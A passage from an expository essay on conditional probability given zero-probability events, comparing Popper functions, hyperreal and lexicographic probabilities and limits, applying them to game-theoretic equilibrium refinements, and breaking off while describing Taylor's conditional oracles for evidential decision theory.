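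Halpern shows why it matters which conditions are permitted, using an example with four possibilities where only pairs of them are permitted as conditions. The axioms then allow w3 to be twice as likely as w1, w4 as likely as w3, w2 twice as likely as w4, and w1 as likely as w2. Together, these comparisons imply that w2 is four times as likely as itself. CP3 would rule this out if the set of all four possibilities were also a permitted condition. Such an inconsistency can't arise for an agent that conditions only on its own actions, because no possibility belongs to two actions.

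In the A/B example, A pays 20 in state s1 and 0 in s2, B pays 10 in both, and the agent is certain that it will take B. Let r be its probability for s1 given A. The axioms require the following:

- By CP1, P(A given A) = 1.
- By CP2, P(s2 given A) = 1 − r.
- By CP3, P(A and s1 given A or B) = r × P(A given A or B), which is 0 = r × 0.

Any r from 0 to 1 satisfies all three, so A can be worth anything from 0 to 20. Taking conditional probability as basic allows the agent to have an opinion about A, but the axioms don't determine what that opinion is.

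They do settle the 5-and-10 problem. If the agent gets 10 dollars in every possibility where it takes the 10-dollar bill, then "it takes the 10" and "it takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars" are the same event. By CP1 this event has probability 1 given that the agent takes the 10, even if the agent is certain to take the 5.

The axioms also require probabilities given different zero-probability conditions to be consistent with each other. Suppose there is a third state, and that given A the states s1, s2 and s3 have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. By CP3, the probability of s1 given "A and not s3" must be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4.

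For decisions, every available action must also be a permitted condition. In Brickhill and Horsten's version of the axioms, any proposition can serve as a condition, but every proposition has probability 1 given an impossible one. If taking the 10 were impossible in this sense under an agent's Popper function, the agent would assign probability 1, given that it takes the 10, both to getting 10 dollars and to getting nothing.

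### A proof for finite spaces

Demski has tentatively suggested that limits and hyperreals are equivalent. When there are finitely many possibilities, one can prove both directions of this equivalence, except when a sequence of conditional probabilities has no limit.

A sequence of fully mixed distributions P₁, P₂, P₃, … that converges to P gives a sequence of real numbers P₁(w), P₂(w), P₃(w), … for each possibility w. When the hyperreals are constructed from sequences of real numbers and an ultrafilter, this sequence represents a hyperreal number, written P*(w).

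- Every term of the sequence is positive, so P*(w) is positive.
- At every position the terms for all the possibilities add up to 1, so the hyperreals add up to 1.
- The sequence converges to P(w), so P*(w) is infinitely close to P(w).

P* therefore satisfies the infinitesimal definition. The sequence of ratios Pₙ(X and A) / Pₙ(A) represents the hyperreal P*(X and A) / P*(A). If these ratios converge, their limit is the standard part of that hyperreal, so the two definitions agree.

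For the other direction, start with a hyperreal distribution P* that gives every possibility a positive probability and is infinitely close to P. Represent each P*(w) by a sequence of real numbers, and let pₙ(w) be the nth term. At some positions these terms may be negative or fail to add up to 1. But P* is a fully mixed distribution, so the positions where the terms are all positive and add up to 1 form a large set, in the ultrafilter's sense. Now choose a whole number m and impose two more requirements on position n:

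- pₙ(w) is within 1/m of P(w), for every possibility w.
- pₙ(X and A) / pₙ(A) is within 1/m of st( P*(X and A) / P*(A) ), for every event X and every non-empty event A.

Each requirement holds on a large set of positions, because it concerns two hyperreals that differ by an infinitesimal, and so by less than 1/m. Finitely many possibilities give only finitely many requirements, so the positions that satisfy all of them also form a large set. No finite set is large, so for each m, infinitely many positions satisfy all the requirements.

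We can pick a position that qualifies for m = 1, then a later one that qualifies for m = 2, and so on. The distributions at these positions are fully mixed and converge to P. For every condition, the conditional probabilities along this same sequence converge to the standard parts of the corresponding conditional probabilities under P*.

If P* takes its values in R(ε), one can replace ε with 1/n without using the ultrafilter. Suppose P*(A and s1) = 3ε and P*(A and s2) = ε + ε². These become 3/n and 1/n + 1/n², so the probability of s1 given A is 3/(4 + 1/n), which tends to 3/4. The infinitesimal definition gives st(3/(4 + ε)), which is also 3/4.

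Both definitions yield functions that satisfy CP1 to CP3, since each Pₙ does, and both limits and standard parts preserve sums and products. Conversely, on a finite space, every Popper function that permits all non-empty conditions comes from such a sequence. This follows from a theorem that the economist Peter Hammond proved in 1994. As Halpern reports it, these functions correspond one to one to the lexicographic probability systems whose distributions have no possibilities in common and together cover the whole space. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel had claimed this correspondence without proof, and Halpern extends it to Popper functions with fewer permitted conditions.

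Halpern's construction separates the possibilities into layers. The first layer is the smallest event with probability 1, and μ0 is the distribution given that event. The second is the smallest event with probability 1 conditional on everything outside the first, and μ1 is the distribution given that event. Further layers are defined in the same way until no permitted conditions remain. In the A/B example with r = 1/4, the first layer is B (if B can occur with either state), so μ0 is the agent's own distribution P. The second layer is A, and μ1 gives 1/4 to "A and s1" and 3/4 to "A and s2". The mixtures (1 − 1/n)μ0 + (1/n)μ1 form a suitable sequence, and (1 − ε)μ0 + εμ1 is a suitable hyperreal distribution.

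### Sequences that never settle down

The proof showed that the definitions agree if the ratios converge, but the ratios may not converge. Suppose that under Pₙ the agent takes A with probability 1/(n + 1). Given A, the probability of s1 is n/(n + 1) when n is odd and 1/(n + 1) when n is even. If the remaining probability goes to B, divided among the states in the same proportions as under P, these distributions are fully mixed and converge to P, but the probability of s1 given A does not converge.

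| n | P(s1 given A) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 6.67 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 19.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.20 | 10 |

Like the ratio formula, the limit definition gives A no value here. The hyperreal distribution built from the same sequence always gives A a value. If the odd positions form a large set, the probability of s1 given A is infinitely close to 1, A is worth 20, and the agent takes A. If the even positions form a large set, the probability is infinitely close to 0, A is worth nothing, and the agent takes B.

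This is a small advantage, because nothing in the agent's beliefs favours the odd positions over the even ones. An agent that uses limits can make the same arbitrary choice by discarding every second distribution. On a finite space, it can always choose a subsequence along which all the conditional probabilities converge, because there are finitely many of them and each lies between 0 and 1.

Defining conditional probabilities as long-run averages would violate CP3, although it may seem fairer. In the table, P(s1 given A) averages 1/2, which would make A and B tie. To see the violation, suppose V entails X and X entails U, and P(V given X) and P(X given U) alternate in step between near 1 and near 0. Each averages 1/2, so CP3 requires P(V given U) to be 1/4. But P(V given U) is the product of the two at each position, so it also alternates between near 1 and near 0 and averages 1/2. An ultrafilter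 avoids this conflict because it uses the same large sets of positions for every ratio.

An agent that takes its probabilities from R(ε) never has this difficulty. Replacing ε with 1/n turns each conditional probability into a ratio of polynomials in 1/n, and such a ratio can't alternate forever between two values as n grows.

### Ties that real numbers leave unbroken

Hyperreal distributions can also contain information that real-valued conditional probabilities lose. In Halpern's example, two states are almost equally likely, and their probabilities can be written as 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. The agent prefers a dollar bet on the first state to a dollar bet on the second, but not if the second bet pays slightly more.

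A second agent gives each state exactly 1/2. After rounding, both agents assign probability 1/2 to each state given that one or the other holds, and 1 to each state given itself. They therefore have the same Popper function, but the second agent is indifferent between the dollar bets. No Popper function can reproduce the first agent's preferences. If it gives the states equal probabilities, the bets tie. If it makes the first state more likely by some real amount, a sufficiently small increase in the second bet's payout won't change the preference.

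A sequence of distributions can contain the same information. Under the distributions (1/2 + 1/n, 1/2 − 1/n), the first bet is better for every n from 3 on, although the two bets have equal value in the limit. An agent that uses the sequence can break this tie, as can one that keeps infinitesimal differences, by preferring an action whenever it has the higher value under all but finitely many of the distributions.

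One reason to break such ties is to avoid weakly dominated actions. Let A still pay 20 in s1 and 0 in s2, but let B now pay 20 in s1 and 10 in s2. B is never worse than A and is better in s2. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take B and that the state is s1, and let:

P*(A and s1) = ε

P*(B and s2) = ε

P*(A and s2) = cε²

where c is a positive real number and the remaining probability goes to "B and s1". The probability of s2 is then about cε given A and about ε given B. Ignoring terms in ε² and smaller:

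value of A = 20 − 20cε

value of B = 20 − 10ε

Both round to 20, so an agent that compares rounded values may take the dominated action. If it keeps the infinitesimals, its choice depends on c. When c = 1, the state is independent of the action (to within smaller terms), and B is worth 10ε more than A. When c = 1/4, A is worth 20 − 5ε, and the agent prefers the dominated action because taking A is evidence against s2. So infinitesimals keep an evidential agent from choosing weakly dominated actions only if the agent also regards the state as independent of what it does. EDT also departs from dominance in Newcomb's problem because the action is evidence about the state, but there the difference in value is a real number rather than an infinitesimal.

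The corresponding lexicographic system doesn't depend on c. In that system, μ0 assigns probability 1 to "B and s1", μ1 assigns probability 1/2 to each of "A and s1" and "B and s2", and μ2 assigns probability 1 to "A and s2". The list alone doesn't determine which action a tie-breaking EDT agent should take.

This does not conflict with Halpern's theorem that hyperreal distributions and lexicographic systems are equivalent on finite spaces. He calls two of them equivalent if they rank all bets in the same way, and each of those rankings uses one distribution over the whole space. EDT compares expected utility given A with expected utility given B, which brings in products of probabilities such as P*(A and s2) × P*(B). Halpern notes a related effect, that two events can be independent under one distribution but not under an equivalent one. For example, each event may have probability ε under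 both distributions, while the probability that they occur together is ε² under the first and ε³ under the second.

A drawback of keeping infinitesimal differences is that preferences can change abruptly in the limit. In an example of Halpern's with three states, the first has probability 1/3 − 1/n and the second 1/3 − ε. The agent considers the second state more likely for every n, but the preference reverses in the limit because the first probability approaches 1/3, which is greater than 1/3 − ε.

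### Infinite spaces

Hájek's dart argument also restricts the scope of the limit definition. If an agent can bid any real amount in an auction, no real-valued distribution gives every bid a positive probability, so the sequence of fully mixed distributions that the definition requires doesn't exist. A hyperreal distribution, however, can give every bid an infinitesimal probability.

When there are countably infinitely many possibilities, fully mixed distributions exist, but the proof of equivalence does not work without changes. It uses the fact that the intersection of finitely many large sets is large, and the intersection of infinitely many large sets may not be. For example, the set of positions after the mth is large for every m, but no position belongs to all of these sets.

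Spohn proved in 1986 that Popper functions and lexicographic systems still correspond one to one on infinite spaces if all the probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability of a countable union of incompatible events is the sum of their probabilities. A lexicographic system's list of distributions may be infinite, and each distribution after the first must be concentrated on an event that has probability zero under every earlier one.

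Without countable additivity, the correspondence fails. Halpern gives an example due essentially to Robert Stalnaker, in which the possibilities are the whole numbers and the events are the finite sets and their complements. Given a finite set, all its members are equally likely, and given the complement of a finite set, every finite set has probability zero. These conditional probabilities form a Popper function. To match it, a lexicographic system would need a distribution that gives every whole number the same positive real probability, which is impossible, as in the infinite lottery. A hyperreal distribution can match it by giving each number probability ε.

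In a second example, the larger of any two numbers is infinitely more likely than the smaller. A lexicographic system would have to list each number's distribution after those for all larger numbers, so it would have to begin with the largest number, which doesn't exist.

On infinite spaces, hyperreal distributions are more general than lexicographic systems even with countable additivity, if one uses Halpern's definition of limits for the hyperreal case. He considers infinitely many possibilities with probabilities 1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2 and so on. On a finite space, one could add a large enough multiple of the real parts to the infinitesimal parts to make them all positive, and so turn them into a second distribution. Here the real parts shrink faster than the infinitesimal parts, so no multiple is large enough. Halpern proves that no lexicographic system ranks bets as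 this distribution does.

### Whether the approaches amount to the same thing

Popper functions and hyperreal distributions are more closely related. The philosopher Vann McGee proved in 1994 that rounding the conditional probabilities of any hyperreal distribution gives a Popper function, and that every Popper function arises this way. The theorem requires neither a finite space nor countable additivity. Halpern proves essentially the same result and adds a countably additive version.

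Brickhill and Horsten have a similar theorem for non-Archimedean probability, which builds an event's probability from its shares of finite sets. They show that each of its probability functions is infinitely close to some Popper function at every point, and that each Popper function is likewise infinitely close to one of them. They use this to defend Popper's axioms. It is hard to tell from the axioms alone which functions they admit, but shares of finite sets are easier to recognise as probabilities, so the theorem makes it less plausible that some of the admitted functions don't represent probability.

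They also show that the values in their theory can be ordered lexicographically, and conclude that all three approaches are "in a good sense interchangeable". This doesn't contradict Halpern's examples, because his lexicographic systems always have a first distribution and a next one after each distribution except the last, if there is one. The orders of infinitesimals in non-Archimedean probability need not form such a sequence. Halpern suggests studying lists with more general orderings.

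McGee concluded that Popper functions and hyperreal probabilities "amount to the same thing". Halpern accepts the theorem behind this conclusion but considers the conclusion itself far from clear. The theorem pairs each Popper function with the whole class of hyperreal distributions that agree on which events have probability zero and, after rounding to the nearest real number, on every conditional probability. The distributions (1/2 + ε, 1/2 − ε) and (1/2, 1/2) belong to the same class but lead to different choices between the two $1 bets, so grouping distributions by how they rank bets would separate them.

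Which reading is right depends on how the agent uses its probabilities. McGee's is correct for an agent that uses the infinitesimal definition with real utilities and finitely many outcomes. That definition rounds every conditional probability to a real number, so two distributions in the same class give every action the same value. An agent that breaks ties with infinitesimals needs Halpern's finer distinctions, and the example with c shows that an evidential agent may need even finer ones. However, Halpern cites work by Geir Asheim and Andrés Perea, who found that even on finite spaces, Popper functions can represent some conditional preferences that hyperreal distributions and lexicographic systems can't.

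## How game theory treats moves that should never happen

Economists developed lexicographic systems, and several of the other tools described so far, to analyse games. A player can judge her plan only by comparing it with what would happen if she did something else, and that depends on how the other players would react. If everyone is certain she will follow the plan, then by doing something else she would make them react to an event they had given probability zero.

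### Equilibrium and the moves it excludes

A player's strategy specifies what she does at every point where she might have to choose. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to her moves instead of picking one. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

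In a handbook chapter on the foundations of equilibrium, Hillas and Kohlberg describe two ways to understand the concept. An equilibrium can be a set of plans that no player wants to abandon, or a set of beliefs about each other's choices that no player would revise after working out what the others will conclude from their own beliefs. In the second case, the probabilities in a player's mixed strategy measure the others' uncertainty about what she will do, so nobody has to act at random.

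Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, uses a simple game to show how the problem arises. Player 1 can choose D, which ends the game with 1 for each player, or A, which lets player 2 choose. Player 2 then picks a, which gives each player 2, or d, which gives both nothing. Their interests coincide, and they should obviously play A and a.

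But D and d also form a Nash equilibrium. If player 2 plans to pick d, player 1 gets 0 from A and does better with D. If player 1 chooses D, player 2 never moves, so planning to pick d doesn't lower his payoff. As in the 5-and-10 problem, the probability of d given A is 0/0, and player 1 never tests a bad belief about what follows A, because that belief keeps player 1 from choosing A. Hammond points out that player 2's payoffs after A are well defined, so the probability of d given A should be 0 and A should be worth 2.

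Hammond's sequel, *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, contrasts this with decisions that involve only one person. A lone decision maker can delete a chance branch with probability zero from the decision tree and think about it if it ever happens. Player 1 can't delete the branch that begins with A, because her reason for choosing D depends on what would happen there. An evidential agent certain of its own choice is in player 1's position even when it is alone, since the rejected branch has probability zero only because of the agent's own comparison of its options.

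In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy now known as subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the game that begins when the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far, and that no player can later mistake for another part. Selten required the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. This excludes D and d, because picking d is not an equilibrium of the subgame in which player 2 chooses. Subgame perfection doesn't help when a player has to respond to a surprise without knowing exactly what happened.

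### A surprise with two explanations

Suppose player 1 can choose Out, L or R. If she chooses Out, the game ends. Otherwise player 2 learns only that she did not choose Out, then picks x or y. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

L and x form a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 gets 3 and player 2 would get nothing by switching to y. Out and y form another. If player 2 plans to pick y, player 1 gets 2 from Out, 0 from L and 1 from R. If player 1 chooses Out, player 2 gets the same payoff whatever he plans.

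To judge whether y is a sensible plan, let p be player 2's probability that player 1 chose L, given that she did not choose Out:

value of x = p × 1 = p

value of y = (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 3p

Picking y is at least as good as picking x when 3 − 3p ≥ p, or p ≤ 3/4. But if player 2 is certain of Out, p is 0/0, so the equilibrium depends on a number that its strategies don't determine. Player 2 doesn't know whether he is responding to L or R, so no subgame begins with his choice, and subgame perfection therefore doesn't restrict p.

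### Perfect, sequential and proper equilibrium

To deal with such cases, *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten 1975) introduced trembling-hand perfection, which assumes that every player has a small probability of making any available move by mistake. A set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium if some sequence of strategies that give every available move a positive probability converges to it, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the others' strategies at every step of the sequence. If a player may have to move several times, Selten treats her as a team with a separate agent for each choice, so that a mistake at one point doesn't make a mistake at another more likely. He proved that every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has a perfect equilibrium.

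Out and y pass this test. Let player 1 tremble to L and to R with probability 1/n each, and let player 2 tremble to x with probability 1/n. Then p is 1/2, so x is worth 0.5 to player 2 and y is worth 1.5. For player 1, L is worth 3/n and R is worth 1 − 1/n, so Out is still best when n is at least 3.

In a sequential equilibrium, defined by Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, each player has a belief about what has happened so far at every point where he might have to choose, even if he never expects to reach it. The strategies and beliefs must meet two conditions:

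- Every choice is optimal from that point on, given the player's beliefs there and everyone's strategies.
- The beliefs are consistent, which means that some sequence of fully mixed strategies converges to the equilibrium strategies, and the beliefs calculated from it with the ratio formula converge to the players' beliefs.

Consistency is the limit definition of conditional probability, restricted to sequences in which the players choose independently. It allows any value of p in the worked game, because player 1 can tremble to L with probability a/n and to R with probability b/n. Out and y therefore form a sequential equilibrium for any p up to 3/4.

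Selten's condition is stricter, because a strategy has to be optimal along the sequence and not only in the limit. A game from Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, shows the difference. Both players choose at the same time, and player 1 picks the row:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
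| Bottom | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Top and Left form a Nash equilibrium, which is also sequential because neither player has to respond to an unexpected move. But Middle is as good as Top against Left and better against the other two columns, so player 1 prefers Middle if there is any chance that player 2 trembles. The equilibrium is therefore not perfect. In two-player games, a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

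Such discrepancies depend on ties between payoffs. In *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen combine their own theorem with an earlier one to show that perfect and sequential equilibrium are equivalent in generic games, meaning games without special coincidences among the payoffs.

Middle and Centre form a perfect equilibrium, but this depends on which mistakes player 1 is more likely to make. If she plays Top by mistake, player 2 gets 1 more from Centre than from Right, and if she plays Bottom by mistake, he gets 1 less. He therefore plays Centre only if Top is at least as likely a mistake as Bottom. This seems implausible, because against Centre she would lose 1 by playing Top and nothing by playing Bottom.

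Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) excludes such cases by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer. The definition uses strategies that give every move a positive probability. If move a is worse for a player than move b, given how the others are playing, the probability of a must be at most ε times that of b, where ε is a small positive number. An equilibrium is proper if it is the limit of such strategies as ε approaches zero. Player 1 must then play Top far less often than Bottom, so player 2 switches to Right, and only Bottom and Right remain. Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are perfect.

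Blume and colleagues restate these definitions without trembles by giving each player a lexicographic system of beliefs that covers everything the opponent might do. With two players, an equilibrium is perfect if some such beliefs support it. It is proper if those beliefs also respect preferences, so that each player considers a worse move by the other infinitely less likely than a better one. The restatement shows that players don't need to make mistakes, only to have beliefs about which mistakes are more likely.

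### Two rules that disagree

Out and y satisfy Myerson's rule in the worked game. Suppose player 2 picks y except for a small tremble. Player 1 then gets about 1 less from R than from Out, and about 2 less from L, so L must be far rarer than R. With ε at 0.01, for example, she could play R with probability 0.005 and L with probability 0.00005, and player 2 could pick x with probability 0.005. Then p is about 0.01, so player 2 is right to pick y, and player 1 is right to choose Out.

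One might instead require dominated moves to be far less likely than other moves. R is dominated, because it gives player 1 at most 1 and Out always gives her 2. L is not dominated, because it gives her 3 if player 2 picks x. If we swap the two probabilities, so that L has 0.005 and R has 0.00005, p is about 0.99. Player 2 now gets 0.99 from x and only 0.03 from y, so he picks x. Player 1 then gets 3 from L, so the equilibrium in which she chooses Out disappears.

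| Assumption about player 1's trembles | P(L given not Out) | Player 2's best choice | Out and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and R equally likely | 1/2 | y | survive |
| Costlier mistakes far rarer | near 0 | y | survive |
| Dominated moves far rarer | near 1 | x | fail |

Each rule is reasonable for a different kind of player. Myerson's rule suits a player who makes mistakes but takes more care when more is at stake. The dominance rule suits a player who acts deliberately. If player 1 gave up a certain 2 on purpose, she must have been hoping for 3, which she can get only from L. Game theorists call this forward induction. The difficulty is similar to the surgeon's, whose chance of success with cut B depended on whether she made it by accident. Player 2 needs to know why something he was certain would not happen has happened, and he can't infer the reason from that certainty.

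The dominance rule has one advantage here, which is that R is worse than Out whatever player 1 expects. Myerson's rule ranks L below R only because she expects y, and that ranking is then part of the justification for y. If she expected x, L would be her best move and R her worst, so L and x are a proper equilibrium too. But player 2 can use the fact that R is worse than Out only if he thinks player 1 chose deliberately. If she meant to choose Out and slipped, she might just as easily have landed on R.

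Kim (2014), in *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria*, treats proper equilibrium as one example of a general type, in which an equilibrium has to survive only those sequences of trembles that have some specified property. The strictest alternative requires it to survive every sequence, which would make choosing a rule unnecessary. L and x pass this test, because small trembles can't outweigh player 1's advantage of 1 from L over Out, or player 2's advantage from x over y. Out and y fail it, because some sequences have p above 3/4. Some games have no equilibrium that survives every sequence, so a theory meant to cover all games has to favour some trembles over others.

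### Independence when several players might tremble

With three or more players, someone who is surprised may have to decide which of the others deviated. Suppose players 1 and 2 are each certain to stay, and player 3 learns only that at least one of them has moved. Let player 1 move with probability a/n and player 2 with probability b/n, independently. As n grows, the probability that both moved, ab/n², becomes negligible compared with the probability that only one did. In the limit, player 3 assigns probability a/(a + b) to only player 1 having moved and b/(a + b) to only player 2 having moved.

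Kreps and Wilson claimed that a single alternative guess about the strategies the others were following can always explain consistent beliefs. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, gave a counterexample. The three-player case shows how the claim can fail. With a = b, player 3 assigns probability 1/2 to each of the others being the only one who moved. A single guess can rule out both moving only if it assumes that one of them never moves. The other must then be the one who moved, so no single guess produces the probabilities of 1/2.

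Player 3 can get these beliefs by mixing two guesses, one in which only player 1 moves and one in which only player 2 does. This correlates the players' moves, since if player 3 learned that player 1 stayed, he would know that player 2 moved. Kreps and Ramey note that such correlation arises naturally if one thinks no action can have probability zero. They also found that where a single guess does exist, it can conflict with sequential equilibrium's assumption that everyone will follow the equilibrium from then on.

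It is also harder to say what independence means. The usual test reduces to 0 = 0 for moves of probability zero, as it did for an action and a state, so it can't detect a connection between the players' mistakes. Halpern compares several stricter tests. One possibility is to require that learning either player's exact move never changes the other's probabilities by more than an infinitesimal. The following example, adapted from Halpern's, shows that this is too weak. Player 1 has a planned move and two possible mistakes, S and T, and player 2 has a planned move and one mistake:

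| | Player 2 follows the plan | Player 2 makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 follows the plan | 1 − 3ε − 3ε² | ε |
| Player 1 makes mistake S | ε | ε² |
| Player 1 makes mistake T | ε | 2ε² |

Whatever either player does, the other is still almost certain to have followed the plan, so the moves pass the test. But if someone learns that player 1 made a mistake, S and T are about equally likely. If he also learns that player 2 made a mistake, the probability of S drops to ε²/(ε² + 2ε²), or 1/3, so player 2's mistake is evidence about which mistake player 1 made. Halpern's approximate independence rules this out by applying the test after conditioning on any set of possible moves, such as "S or T".

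Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny proposed a still stronger condition in 1997. The players' conditional probabilities must be the limit of a sequence of ordinary distributions, each of which makes the players' moves independent in the usual sense. Halpern proves that this condition holds if and only if some hyperreal distribution makes the moves exactly independent and gives the right conditional probabilities after rounding. Blume and colleagues have a similar condition for lexicographic systems, which they use to characterise perfect and proper equilibrium in games with more than two players. They claimed without proof that it could also be stated in terms of sequences. Halpern could prove this only by assuming that the infinitesimals belong to a number system with the same first-order laws as the real numbers, and he doesn't know whether the assumption is necessary.

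### Hammond's case for infinitesimals

Hammond uses the problem of independence to argue that games require probabilities with infinitesimal values. If two players choose independently, each player's own probabilities should determine the probability of any combination of moves. He thinks this must hold in a game tree, because the tree should already include anything that would make the moves depend on each other. For example, if bad weather makes both players more likely to slip, the weather should appear as a separate chance event.

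Popper functions don't meet this requirement. In the three-player case, player 1's Popper function specifies only that she stays with probability 1, and that if she moves, she moves. Player 2's specifies the same about him. Hammond shows that two such functions can be combined in infinitely many ways, all of which satisfy a fairly strict definition of independence. Player 3 can therefore know both functions and still assign any probability from 0 to 1 to player 1 having moved, given that exactly one of them did.

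Lexicographic systems have a similar defect, because an ordered list has no obvious rule for multiplication. If player 1 makes a second-order mistake and player 2 makes a third-order one, their separate lists don't determine where the combination belongs in a joint list.

Infinitesimal probabilities can be multiplied like any others. If player 1 moves with probability ε and player 2 with probability 3ε, the probability that only player 1 moved is ε(1 − 3ε), and the probability that only player 2 did is 3ε(1 − ε). Given that at least one of them moved, the probability that only player 1 did is within an infinitesimal of 1/4. If player 2 instead moves with probability ε², that conditional probability is within an infinitesimal of 1. Hammond concludes that the probabilities in a game should take values in R(ε) or in something larger.

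This is a good argument against using Popper functions or lexicographic systems for independent moves, but it is weaker against limits. One can also multiply sequences term by term, and trembles of 1/n and 3/n give the same answer of 1/4. Both methods still require the assumption that player 2 is three times as likely to move as player 1.

### When a player's own deviation is evidence

All these equilibrium concepts evaluate a deviation by changing one player's move and holding the others' strategies fixed. In the worked game, when player 1 considers L, she assumes that player 2 still plans to pick y, so L is worth 0. If the players' trembles are independent, conditioning on L gives the same result, because the probability of x given L equals the overall probability of x, which approaches zero.

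The limit definition of conditional probability doesn't by itself require independence. Suppose player 1 is an evidential agent who is certain of Out and y, and she uses distributions in which:

Pₙ(L and x) = 3/n

Pₙ(L and y) = 1/n

These probabilities go to zero in the limit, so they are compatible with her certainty. But the probability of x given L is 3/4, so L is worth 3/4 × 3 = 2.25, and she prefers it to Out. In general, she prefers L if the probability of x given L is above 2/3. She treats her choice as evidence about player 2's plan, which might be reasonable if the two of them reason in similar ways. She doesn't think choosing L would cause him to change his plan, since he never learns whether she chose L or R.

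Hillas and Kohlberg explain why equilibrium theory usually doesn't treat one player's choice as evidence about the other's. They consider an observer who knows exactly as much as the players know about each other. If rational people with the same information analyse it in the same way, the observer can't learn anything about player 2 by seeing what player 1 does, because player 1 had no information that the observer lacked.

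Robert Aumann objected that players often have private information that the description of the game leaves out. He replaced Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium, in which a player's move may be evidence about the others' moves. Each move with positive probability must be a best response to what the others do conditional on that move. Hillas and Kohlberg note that this condition is vacuous for a move of probability zero.

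Suppose we remove Out from the worked game, and the players toss a coin that both can see. They play L and x if it lands heads, and R and y if it lands tails. This is a correlated equilibrium. After tails, player 1 expects y, so R gives her 1 and L would give her 0.

An evidential agent who knew only the overall probabilities would value L at 3 and R at 1, because player 2 plays x when she plays L and y when she plays R, so she would always want to play L. If she has seen the coin land tails, she must condition on that too, but the players always follow the coin, so "tails and L" has probability zero. Aumann's definition still compares L with R by holding y fixed. The evidential agent first needs to know whether player 2 would be likely to ignore the coin in the cases where she does.

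Hillas and Kohlberg's argument doesn't settle this, because it shows only that an observer learns nothing from a choice he could have predicted. If player 1 does something that the shared analysis ruled out, the observer learns that the analysis failed in her case, and player 2 was relying on the same analysis. Kreps and Ramey raise a similar doubt about the standard restrictions on beliefs. They suggest that once trembles have made some correlation between players seem natural, other kinds may seem reasonable too, including some that sequential equilibrium doesn't allow.

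## An evidential agent that uses limits: conditional oracles

The limit definition starts from the agent's beliefs about its own choice, but an EDT agent's choice depends on those beliefs, so the agent still has to find a fixed point. Conditional-oracle EDT (COEDT), which Taylor proposed in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, solves for the beliefs and the choice together. It builds the limits into a hypothetical device that the agent consults.

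### Reflective oracles

Two programs can't predict each other by running each other's code, because each would wait forever for the other to finish. A faster method of prediction wouldn't help in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the sides match and player 2 wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that predicted each other correctly, the loser would always have had a reason to show the other side.

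Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this difficulty with a device that sometimes answers at random. Any program can ask the device, called an oracle, whether some program M returns 1 with probability greater than p. A reflective oracle follows three rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
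- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, at random if necessary.

M may query the oracle. Suppose M queries whether M itself returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 and M would always return 0. If it were below 1/2, M would always return 1. So the probability must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability.

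Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist and use them to build CDT agents. Suppose an agent has two actions, with utilities u0 and u1 between 0 and 1. It writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u1 − u0 + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes the answer as its action. When several such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium can arise from some reflective oracle.

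In this set-up, separate calls to the oracle are independent even when the question is the same, so two copies of an agent may act differently. *MIRIx Stanford report* (2015), an account of a workshop that Taylor attended, describes a variant with deterministic oracles. We draw one oracle at random, and every program consults it. Copies of an agent then act alike, so an agent's action can be evidence about what its copies do. The participants ran out of time before they found a way for agents to use this evidence.

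### Comparing two conditional probabilities

Taylor's later proposal changes the question that programs ask. Take a finite set of programs, each of which always halts and returns 0 or 1. They may flip coins and consult the oracle. A conditional oracle takes four of these programs, m1, n1, m2 and n2, and answers the question:

Is P(m1 = 1 given n1 = 1) greater than P(m2 = 1 given n2 = 1)?

It answers 1 for "greater" and 0 for "less".

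The decision problem is a program U, which contains the agent's program A and returns 1 or 0 as the agent's utility. U can represent a utility between 0 and 1 by flipping a coin, so the expected utility is the probability that U returns 1. The agent asks whether U is more likely to return 1 given A = 1 than given A = 0, and uses the answer as its action.

Each conditional oracle is a fixed list of answers. The problem with the two bills needs three programs (U, A, and one that returns the opposite of A), so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible questions and 2⁸¹ possible oracles. Let Q be a probability distribution over these oracles, and write Q(n1) for the probability that n1 returns 1 when we draw the oracle from Q. Taylor states what counts as an accurate answer without dividing:

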